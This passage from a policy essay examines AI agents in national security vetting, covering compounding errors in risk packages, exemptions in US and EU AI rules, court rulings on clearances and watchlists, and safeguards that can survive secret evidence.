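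The worry behind this is serious. Republicans on the House Select Committee on China alleged that the Pentagon had subsidized 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said in its *ICYMI* (2026) that research money must not contribute to the rise of China's military. Two people can't read 27,000 sets of forms. Even Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants much more human expertise, thinks AI should do the laborious part, such as comparing the organizations on a form with a blacklist.

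But the committee's report, prepared partly with AI, shows how the work can go wrong. It named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also counted a paper by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, when the paper had only cited Pentagon-funded work. The researchers could have corrected these errors in minutes if someone had asked.

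People make these mistakes without AI too. Under the China Initiative, a program of the first Trump administration, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Navy Times that investigators had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. He fears that AI trained on publication records will make the same mistakes. But David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, argues that automation can pick out what matters from many duplicate alerts, as long as human analysts judge context and intent.

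The Pentagon doesn't disclose the criteria or weights behind its threat assessments, whether people or machines make them, so a researcher it flags will have trouble finding out why. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) found that NASA and the two main civilian science funders have written procedures for telling institutions about an allegation and letting them respond and appeal, while the Pentagon hasn't fully documented how it handles allegations. None of the five agencies GAO examined had assessed whether its safeguards prevent discrimination. The university usually responds to an allegation on the researcher's behalf, and it may care more about keeping its funder happy than about defending the researcher.

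Figures on how many people an agency flags don't help much either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026) reports that five agencies found them while checking over 28,000 proposals from small businesses. Without knowing how many of the risks were real, nobody can tell whether the screening works.

### What small findings add up to

DCSA's plan leaves the conclusion to a human analyst. This is a limited safeguard because the analyst sees only the package, and small errors can combine to make a package that is convincing but misleading.

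Suppose the AI makes 50 small decisions about each of 10,000 loyal employees, such as whether a debt is overdue or a foreign contact is unreported. Each decision has a 1% chance of being wrongly unfavorable. If the errors are independent, about 40% of these employees will have at least one false mark against them. Far fewer will have three or more:

chance of three or more = 1 − 0.605 − 0.306 − 0.076 ≈ 1.4%

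The three numbers subtracted are the chances that a loyal person has zero, one or two false marks. That leaves about 140 loyal people with three marks each. An analyst who opens one of their packages sees three separate findings from a tool that is right 99% of the time, and may well conclude that the person is almost certainly a risk. But if there are ten spies and they all have three marks too, only one in 15 packages with three marks belongs to a spy.

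Errors often share a cause, which makes this worse. If the AI confuses an employee with someone of the same name, as Pruitt's agent did, the stranger's debts, address and trips abroad may all enter the package. The analyst will think three findings support each other when they all come from the same mistake.

Even a package with no errors can mislead. Imagine that a materials scientist, Grace Liu, applies for a Pentagon grant. The AI finds that she wrote a paper in 2021 with someone at a Chinese laboratory, that an old web page lists her at a university in Chengdu, that she sends money to China every month, and that her form lists no foreign funding. All of this is true, but her co-author moved to that laboratory after the paper came out, she left Chengdu in 2014, and the money pays for her mother's care. The AI summarizes the findings as "undisclosed ties to China", and an analyst who reads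 only the summary won't think to ask what the money is for.

The package should therefore link every finding to its source, group findings from the same record, and include checks that found nothing. Liu should get to explain the findings before anyone decides. DCSA could also test the method by giving some analysts the package and others the full file on the same people, then comparing their conclusions. If the analysts with packages are much more suspicious, the AI is influencing the decisions more than the agency intends.

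### When a suspicion should count

A lawful standard for trustworthiness decisions should pass four tests: it names its criteria in advance, relies on facts that the person can check, draws no inference from protected traits such as ethnicity, and sets an expiry date for every flag. Here is how some possible entries in a file would fare:

| Entry | Could it justify an adverse decision? |
| --- | --- |
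| "Did not disclose a 2025 grant from a foreign university, as the form requires; contract attached" | Yes, if the person has had a chance to respond |
| "Co-author works at a laboratory in Wuhan" | No, because co-authorship alone breaks no rule |
| "Not a Dutch national" | No, because it treats a protected trait as a sign of dishonesty |
| "Pupils widened at question 14" | No, because nobody can check what caused it |
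| "Risk score: 87 out of 100" | No, because it names neither a criterion nor a fact |

The Pentagon and the Dutch government preferred to keep their criteria secret. Yet the US already publishes its security clearance guidelines, which cover matters such as debt, drug use and foreign influence and list what counts in a person's favor. Publishing a criterion doesn't always help people evade it. A researcher who learns that undisclosed foreign funding leads to a flag can avoid one by disclosing the funding, which is what the Pentagon wants. The agency can still keep its sources and detection methods secret.

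Protected traits are harder to handle in national security than in benefits, because foreign ties can matter. An agency can legitimately be concerned that someone's brother works for a foreign intelligence service, but not that the person was born in the same country as him. US law already requires agencies to protect research without targeting people for their race, ethnicity or national origin. Removing those fields from the data isn't enough. Amsterdam's welfare model didn't use nationality, but it still wrongly flagged more people with non-Western nationalities. An agency should also rerun saved files with different names and birthplaces to see whether the assessment changes.

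Old suspicions do harm too. The Dutch tax authority kept a blacklist of possible fraudsters, and in 2022 the data protection regulator fined it €3.7 million, partly for keeping entries too long. An agency could let a flag lapse after a year unless a named official cites a new fact to renew it. Some espionage develops slowly, so the agency may need to keep the underlying record for longer, but it shouldn't treat an unproven suspicion as stronger because it is old.

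These tests would sometimes protect a guilty person whose only warning sign was an analyst's hunch. But they restrict only what can justify an adverse decision, so an official could still look for facts because of a hunch or a score. The person should keep their job, grant or benefits while the official looks, unless there is specific evidence of immediate danger.

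## Applying safeguards where national security is invoked

An agency can't show someone the facts behind a suspicion if those facts are secret. Suppose one finding about Grace Liu, the materials scientist who applied for a Pentagon grant, came from an intercepted phone call. If the Pentagon told her about it, she would learn that the US had been listening, and so would anyone she told. Governments have mostly dealt with this by exempting national security work from their AI rules, but the exemptions cover much more than secret evidence.

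### What the exemptions cover

M-25-21 excludes AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category of government information system. Intelligence agencies also don't have to follow its seven practices in their other systems, although the Office of Management and Budget encourages them to. They don't have to publish a list of their AI uses, and the Defense Department doesn't have to list individual uses. So someone who loses a security clearance at the Pentagon may have no way to look up whether AI played a part.

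The EU's AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exemption can therefore cover private contractors. The word "exclusively" is its main limit. Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that a system the police also use for ordinary public security must comply with the Act.

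She also argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that governments are exempt from EU law on national security grounds only when they act without involving private companies. Because that ruling still governs data protection, an agent that searches records airlines or phone companies had to hand over could fall outside the AI Act and still be subject to EU data protection law.

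National security is hard to distinguish from public security. The court treats a threat to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, and threats to public security as general and permanent. A developer can't easily apply that test before selling a product. Vogiatzoglou also reports fears that governments will stretch the exemption to cover border control.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, included a similar exemption in its AI convention. Governments that use it must still respect their other human rights obligations. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exception for national security.

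Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organization set aside most data protection rights, including those on automated decisions, when this is required to safeguard national security. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption is required. Someone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which reviews whether the minister had reasonable grounds. The intelligence services have their own data protection rules, with a similar exemption.

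The British approach is better in principle because an agency must consider whether respecting a particular right would harm security. Under M-25-21, the agency considers what kind of computer system it is using, which may have little bearing on whether a person could safely see their file.

### Is a vetting system a national security system?

Congress defined the category in a 2002 law on information security. Barker (2003), in *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System*, sets out the definition for agencies. A system qualifies if it:

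- involves intelligence activities;
- involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions;
- handles information at all times under the procedures for classified material.

Routine administrative systems, including those for personnel management, can't qualify as critical to a mission. The current law, which CustomsMobile's *44 USC 3552* reproduces, keeps this exception but doesn't extend it to the other five criteria. A personnel system that handles classified information can therefore still be a national security system.

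It is fairly clear that M-25-21 covers AI in most federal vetting. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2024) examined six systems that DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, uses for background investigations. GAO called them critical to vetting but noted in a footnote that they are not national security systems. DCSA isn't an intelligence agency either, so the memo should apply to AI in these systems. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening and dismissing federal employees.

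The answer could change if the agent stored, processed or communicated classified information, which is an item on Barker's checklist. If DCSA connected the agent to one classified database, the agency could argue that M-25-21 no longer applied to any part of the system, even if nearly all of the agent's work still involved credit reports and court records. DCSA could avoid this by searching the classified database through a separate system.

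Whether vetting counts as an intelligence activity also depends on who does it. The CIA and the National Security Agency, for example, can investigate their own staff. Barker counts everything intelligence agencies may do under their main executive order as an intelligence activity, which probably includes this vetting. But the classification changes little, because M-25-21's seven practices don't bind intelligence agencies.

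The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a June order on cybersecurity, uses a wider definition that adds certain defense and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on their agency's mission. A vetting database might well qualify, since hackers who broke into the government's personnel systems in 2015 exposed sensitive records on over 22 million people. M-25-21 keeps the narrower definition, so it would formally still cover such a database, but an agency could easily confuse the two definitions.

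Each agency decides which of its own systems qualify. If agencies disagree about whether a system is critical to a mission, they can take the dispute to the budget office and an interagency committee, but the people whose files are in the system have no say. The White House told that committee to set up a working group by August 2026 to determine which civilian systems belong in the category.

Congress created the category of national security systems to decide who sets a system's cybersecurity standards. A database of secrets needs better protection against hackers, but that's no reason to test its AI less carefully. An agency can secure the data and test the AI thoroughly. The Pentagon already requires DCSA's vetting systems to follow the stricter security guidance, even though they aren't national security systems.

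### The 2024 framework and the memorandum that replaced it

Until June 2026, AI in national security systems had its own rules. The Biden administration issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* in October 2024, along with a presidential memorandum. To avoid gaps, every federal use of AI had to follow either the framework or the ordinary federal policy.

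On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which rescinded the Biden memorandum and its "associated guidance", almost certainly including the framework.

| Issue | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeling someone a suspected terrorist or insider threat | Presumed high-impact, so the agency had to assess the risks, test the AI realistically and look for bias | No specific rule |
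| Inferring someone's emotions | Banned without a lawful and justified reason | No specific rule |
| Making the final decision on asylum or entry to the US | Banned for AI | No specific rule |
| Telling federal staff that AI informed an adverse decision, such as refusing access to classified information | Required, where consistent with law and policy | No specific rule |
| Testing | Required before high-impact uses | Required for reliability and security, with standard methods due in October 2026 |
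| Responsibility | Agency heads, AI officers, governance boards and privacy officials | Commanders and agency heads |

The framework was weaker than it looks in this table. It gave nobody an enforceable right, and many of its duties applied only "as appropriate" or "where practicable". An AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time, but agencies had to publish how many waivers they granted. The duties to notify people and have a human reconsider decisions covered service members, civilian staff and people with a job offer, but not contractors' employees, who also need clearances, or travelers on a watchlist.

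NSPM-11 requires AI to respect the Constitution and civil liberties, and bans its use for unlawful surveillance. But *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that agencies get little guidance on how to meet these requirements. EPIC also objects that parts of the memorandum refer only to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens have rights too. The wording can't take away anyone's constitutional rights, but it might lead an official designing a vetting system to conclude that noncitizens matter less.

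The memorandum also ordered the budget office and the interagency committee to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The policy should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The government doesn't seem to have published the policy by early December, though it could have issued it without making it public.

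A good policy could improve on the framework by offering human review and an appeal to anyone affected, not only federal staff, as M-25-21 does. In the meantime, agencies may still be following their own older policies, but there is no public, government-wide rule written for people whom AI flags inside a national security system.

### What American courts require for clearances

Older law applies whether or not the agency used AI. William Greene was general manager of a company that made military equipment. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to classified information because of alleged Communist associations, relying partly on statements from informants he was never allowed to question. He lost his $18,000-a-year job and found work as a draftsman for $4,400 a year.

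The Supreme Court ruled for Greene in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). When the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, the Court wrote, it must normally let them see the evidence so they can show that it is untrue. But the Court held only that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized a program that took away people's jobs without letting them see the evidence. It did not decide whether the Constitution required this.

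President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gives contractors' employees a written statement of reasons and a hearing, with exceptions for secret evidence. A 1995 order gives federal employees similar rights. The agency must explain an unfavorable decision in as much detail as national security permits, let the person reply, and allow an appeal to a panel. An agency head can withhold a particular procedure by personally certifying that it would damage national security.

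When an agency invokes national security, judges defer heavily to it on the decision itself. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to a laborer at a submarine base because of his criminal convictions and past drinking problems, and he lost his job as a result. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders are poorly placed to predict whether a person will protect secrets.

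That reasoning assumes someone with expertise made the prediction. If an agent assembles a package and an analyst approves its conclusion in two minutes, nobody has exercised the judgment the Court wanted to protect. No court seems to have accepted this argument yet, but it is a good reason for agencies to record what the analyst did.

*Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, allowed courts to hear constitutional claims. The CIA had fired a technician after he told the agency he was gay. A statute let the director dismiss any employee when he thought it advisable, and the Court held that judges couldn't review that decision under ordinary administrative law. But they could still consider whether the dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress hadn't clearly said otherwise.

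The government still argues that *Egan* rules out most constitutional challenges to clearance decisions, and recent cases have tested this. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower behind Trump's first impeachment. In December 2025 federal judge Amir Ali blocked the order while the case continued. He found that the government had probably punished Zaid for representing clients it disliked, without individually assessing whether he was a security risk. Agencies could still revoke his clearance for other reasons through their normal process. The government appealed.

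Zaid could show a motive because the president had announced the decision publicly. Someone flagged by an agent would find that much harder. If the agent treated a Chinese surname as a sign of disloyalty, the person might have a constitutional claim but no way to prove it without access to the agent's records. The agency therefore needs to test its agents for this kind of bias itself.

### Watchlists and the right to know

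The US government's terrorist watchlist included about 1.2 million people in 2017, of whom about 4,600 were US citizens or permanent residents. People on the smaller No Fly List can't board flights to, from or within the US.

The U.S. government used to refuse to confirm whether anyone was on the No Fly List. Thirteen people who had been stopped from flying sued, and in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) a federal judge in Oregon held that this secrecy violated due process. The plaintiffs had no way to correct a mistake because they didn't know what they were supposed to have done. The judge required the government to give them notice and an unclassified account of the reasons, as far as security allowed.

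The government then began to tell US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list and, in some cases, to summarize why. Plaintiffs who stayed on the list complained that the government still withheld some of its reasons and much of its evidence. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit used the *Mathews* test and upheld the new procedure as applied to them. It also rejected an argument that the criteria's reliance on predictions about future conduct made them too vague.

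People on the wider watchlist have less protection. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), American citizens described long delays and searches at the border. The Fourth Circuit ruled against them because they could still travel and the government hadn't damaged their reputations by publishing the list. This is worrying for AI risk labels because a label that agencies quietly share could cause someone trouble at an airport, a bank and a job interview, without any one of these being serious enough to win a lawsuit.

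The government can also avoid a ruling by taking someone off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to remove him if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016 without explanation and argued that this ended his lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court let the case continue, because the government's promise not to list him again based on current information didn't show that it wouldn't repeat the conduct he complained of. The Court didn't decide whether listing him had been lawful.

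In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport the next January. The error took years to uncover. The government fought her lawsuit for eight years, partly by claiming state secrets, although revealing the error would not have exposed any spy or informant. A judge ruled for her in 2014.

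### The Anthropic ruling

In August 2026 a judge examined a national security claim against the AI developer Anthropic. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump banned its products across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

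Judge Rita Lin held that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the government had denied the company the notice due process requires, and that the designation was arbitrary because Hegseth hadn't followed the established process. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. She noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a new model in sensitive areas, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She ruled for the government on a separation of powers claim and on claims against some agencies.

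As of August 28, the Justice Department hadn't told FedScoop whether it would appeal, and Anthropic had a separate case in an appeals court. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a supplier, not a person's clearance, so *Egan* may limit how far individuals can rely on it. Anthropic also had evidence that individuals usually lack, including emails between its chief executive and a senior Pentagon official from the run-up to the dispute. Still, Lin compared the claimed danger with the government's own behavior, and a judge could do the same in an individual's case. If an agency says an employee is too dangerous to keep but waits nine months to suspend their access, the delay is evidence against that claim.

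### What European courts require

*ZZ v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused to let return, largely on the basis of secret evidence. The EU's Court of Justice held that a government may withhold evidence if it persuades a court that disclosure would endanger security. But it must always tell the person the essence of the grounds for the decision, because otherwise they can't defend themselves.

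The UK Supreme Court had taken a different view of vetting in *Home Office v. Tariq* (2011). An immigration officer lost his clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation, and he claimed discrimination. The court let the government rely on secret evidence without telling him even the gist of it, partly because he was seeking damages and his liberty wasn't at stake. That distinction is weak when a person can't work in their profession without a clearance.

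The European Court of Human Rights set out a useful approach in *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020). Romania had expelled two Pakistani students based on classified documents that neither they nor their lawyers could see. The intelligence service gave more detail in a press release than the Romanian courts had given the students. The European court asked whether an independent authority had confirmed the need for secrecy, and whether other safeguards made up for the missing information. It held that the less a government tells someone, the stronger those other safeguards must be. A lawyer with a security certificate could have seen the file, but getting the certificate took longer than the case allowed. The court found that Romania had violated the students' rights and awarded each of them €10,000.

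The EU's Court of Justice dealt directly with machine learning in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about air passenger screening. EU countries compare passengers' booking data with criteria for detecting terrorism and serious crime. The court held that these criteria must be set in advance, so governments may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. The court was also concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged someone, which would make the decision hard to challenge. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed automated matches had found at least five out of six to be wrong.

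Most language models don't keep learning while an agency uses them, so an agent could comply with a narrow reading of the ruling. But if an agency tells its agent to "flag suspicious travel", nobody has set the criteria in advance, and they may vary from run to run. The court's reasoning seems to rule out that kind of instruction too. It would be safer for officials to write the criteria and use the agent only to find the relevant facts.

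### How far the argument for secrecy goes

Supporters of exemptions have four good arguments, and each of them justifies less than a complete exemption.

An agency has to protect its sources. If only three people knew about a meeting, telling someone that the agency knows about it could get an informant killed. That risk can justify withholding the fact, and sometimes a summary of it. But the agency can still test its AI agent, keep a record and let a cleared official review the case.

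Secrecy can also prevent evasion. A foreign intelligence service could send ten applicants with slightly different histories and learn from their refusal letters which details cause suspicion. This is the best argument against a detailed explanation, since thousands of individually harmless letters can together reveal the agency's methods. The argument doesn't apply to mistakes about identity, because telling someone that the debts in their file belong to another person of the same name reveals nothing a spy could use.

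Some decisions are too urgent for a hearing beforehand, such as when an agent flags a passenger forty minutes before takeoff. *Mathews* allows the government to act first and hold the hearing afterwards, so urgency can justify delaying the hearing but not denying it. The argument from urgency hardly applies to most clearance and grant decisions, which take weeks or months.

An AI agent's mistakes are often ordinary ones that a judge can check for. Judges know less than intelligence officers about foreign threats, and may not know whether a particular laboratory works for the Chinese military. But they can check whether the agency investigated the right person, whether a document supports the agent's summary of it, and whether anyone asked for an explanation.

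Much of the evidence in these cases isn't secret. US rules already require officials to mark which parts of a classified document are classified. An agent could carry these marks to each of its findings. If ten of the twelve findings about Liu came from public records, the Pentagon could show her those ten and decide separately what to do about the other two. Officials would still have to check whether the ten findings together revealed a secret.

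### Substitutes for disclosure

The most direct substitute is an unclassified summary, though its usefulness depends on how detailed it is. "You have financial ties to a foreign country" gives Liu almost nothing to answer. "You have sent money to someone in China every month since 2019" lets her explain that she pays for her mother's care, without revealing how the Pentagon found out. But the agency writes the summary and has an interest in keeping it vague. An agent could save staff time by drafting summaries, but it could also leak a secret or make a weak accusation sound reasonable. A cleared official from outside the investigation should compare each summary with the file and judge whether an innocent person could respond to it.

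When even a useful summary would reveal too much, Britain lets a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the secret evidence and challenge it for the person. The main weakness is that after seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. An advocate who reads about Liu's payments can't ask her what they are for. It helps if the advocate interviews her thoroughly beforehand and a judge can approve neutral questions afterwards, such as "Do you support any relatives?"

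Advocates are expensive, but agencies need relatively few. Suppose an agency makes 3,000 adverse decisions a year using secret evidence, 10% of those people appeal, and an advocate spends 40 hours on each appeal. That takes 12,000 hours, or about eight full-time lawyers. The agency would have to give them security clearances before it needs them, or it would repeat Romania's mistake. They would also need access to the agent's log and the right to have the agent rerun the case without a disputed fact, because the file may not show what determined the result.

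An independent inspector with access to every file can find errors in the cases of people who never appeal, which a special advocate can't do. In 2009 the US Justice Department's inspector general examined 68,669 watchlisted identities that the FBI had nominated and found that about 35% were tied to cases with outdated terrorism classifications or classifications unrelated to terrorism. The inspector general could publish this finding without revealing sources or methods.

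Inspectors can usually recommend changes but not order them, and the government may dismiss inspectors who displease it. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, leaving it with too few members to act formally. Inspectors are a much stronger safeguard if the legislature appoints them or a court must approve their removal. They should also be able to suspend an AI agent while the agency using it investigates a fault.

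Agencies can publish error statistics even when every case is secret. Suppose an inspector picks 300 of the watchlist's 4,600 citizens and permanent residents at random and finds that the evidence doesn't support 24 of the entries:

24 ÷ 300 = 8%, with a likely range of about 5% to 12%

This suggests that roughly 230 to 550 people on the list shouldn't be there. Congress and the courts can use that number, and it is of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

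The figures are limited because an inspector can tell whether the evidence met the agency's standard, but not whether the person would have committed an attack. Agencies may also prefer measures that make them look good, such as the share of all travelers wrongly stopped, which will be tiny because most travelers are never flagged. They should publish the share of flags that reviewers dismissed, the share of adverse decisions reversed on appeal, and how long corrections took. If a group is so small that a number could identify someone, the agency can combine several years of data.

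The last substitute is classified testing. An agency can run its agent on old secret files in a closed facility, change names and birthplaces to look for bias, and plant false documents to see whether the agent relies on them. NSPM-11 already calls for standard testing methods at the appropriate classification levels and for an AI test range, so the White House evidently thinks secrecy and testing are compatible.

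Testing is harder here than for unemployment claims because the agency seldom learns whether a decision was right. Tests should focus on what experts can verify, such as whether the AI agent identified the right person, read the whole document and reported its contents accurately. Because outsiders can't check a secret test, an inspector should choose some of the files without telling the agency or the vendor, and publish the overall results.

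No single substitute is enough. A summary or an advocate can correct one person's case but won't show how often the agent fails. An inspector can find a pattern of errors, but Liu would still have no chance to explain her mother's care. An agency that withholds evidence should therefore provide at least one safeguard for correcting individual cases and one for finding patterns, and add more as it withholds more.

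### Which safeguards can survive secrecy

This table applies only when the secrecy is genuine and someone outside the investigation has confirmed it. It covers only the secret part of a case, so the person should still get the ordinary safeguards for everything else.

| Safeguard | When evidence is secret | What the agency can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority for the agent's role | Kept in full | Publish the law or policy that allows it |
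| Testing before use | Kept in full | Test on classified files and publish overall results |
| Criteria set in advance | Adapted | Publish the criteria but withhold detection methods |
| Notice that a decision exists | Adapted | Notify anyone who loses a job, clearance, grant or right to fly; delay notice only during a covert investigation |
| Reasons | Adapted | Give the essence of the case, in enough detail to answer |
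| Access to the evidence | Adapted | Let a cleared advocate see it |
| Full record of the agent's steps | Kept in full | Store it securely and give it to reviewers, advocates and judges |
| Human review before an adverse decision | Kept in full, except in emergencies | Use cleared reviewers, and review urgent decisions immediately afterwards |
| A chance to give one's own account | Kept in full | Hear the person before the decision, or soon after an urgent one |
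| Questioning a secret source | Lost to the person | Have a judge or advocate test the source's reliability |
| Independent appeal | Adapted | Give a cleared judge or panel the whole file and the power to reverse the decision |
| Keeping one's position during an appeal | Adapted | Suspend access to secrets but continue pay or offer other work |
| Finding others affected by the same fault | Kept in full | Search all the records and correct the entries, including in other agencies |
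| Error statistics | Adapted | Publish totals that can't identify a person or source |
| Audits by journalists and researchers | Mostly lost | Give an independent inspector access to every file |
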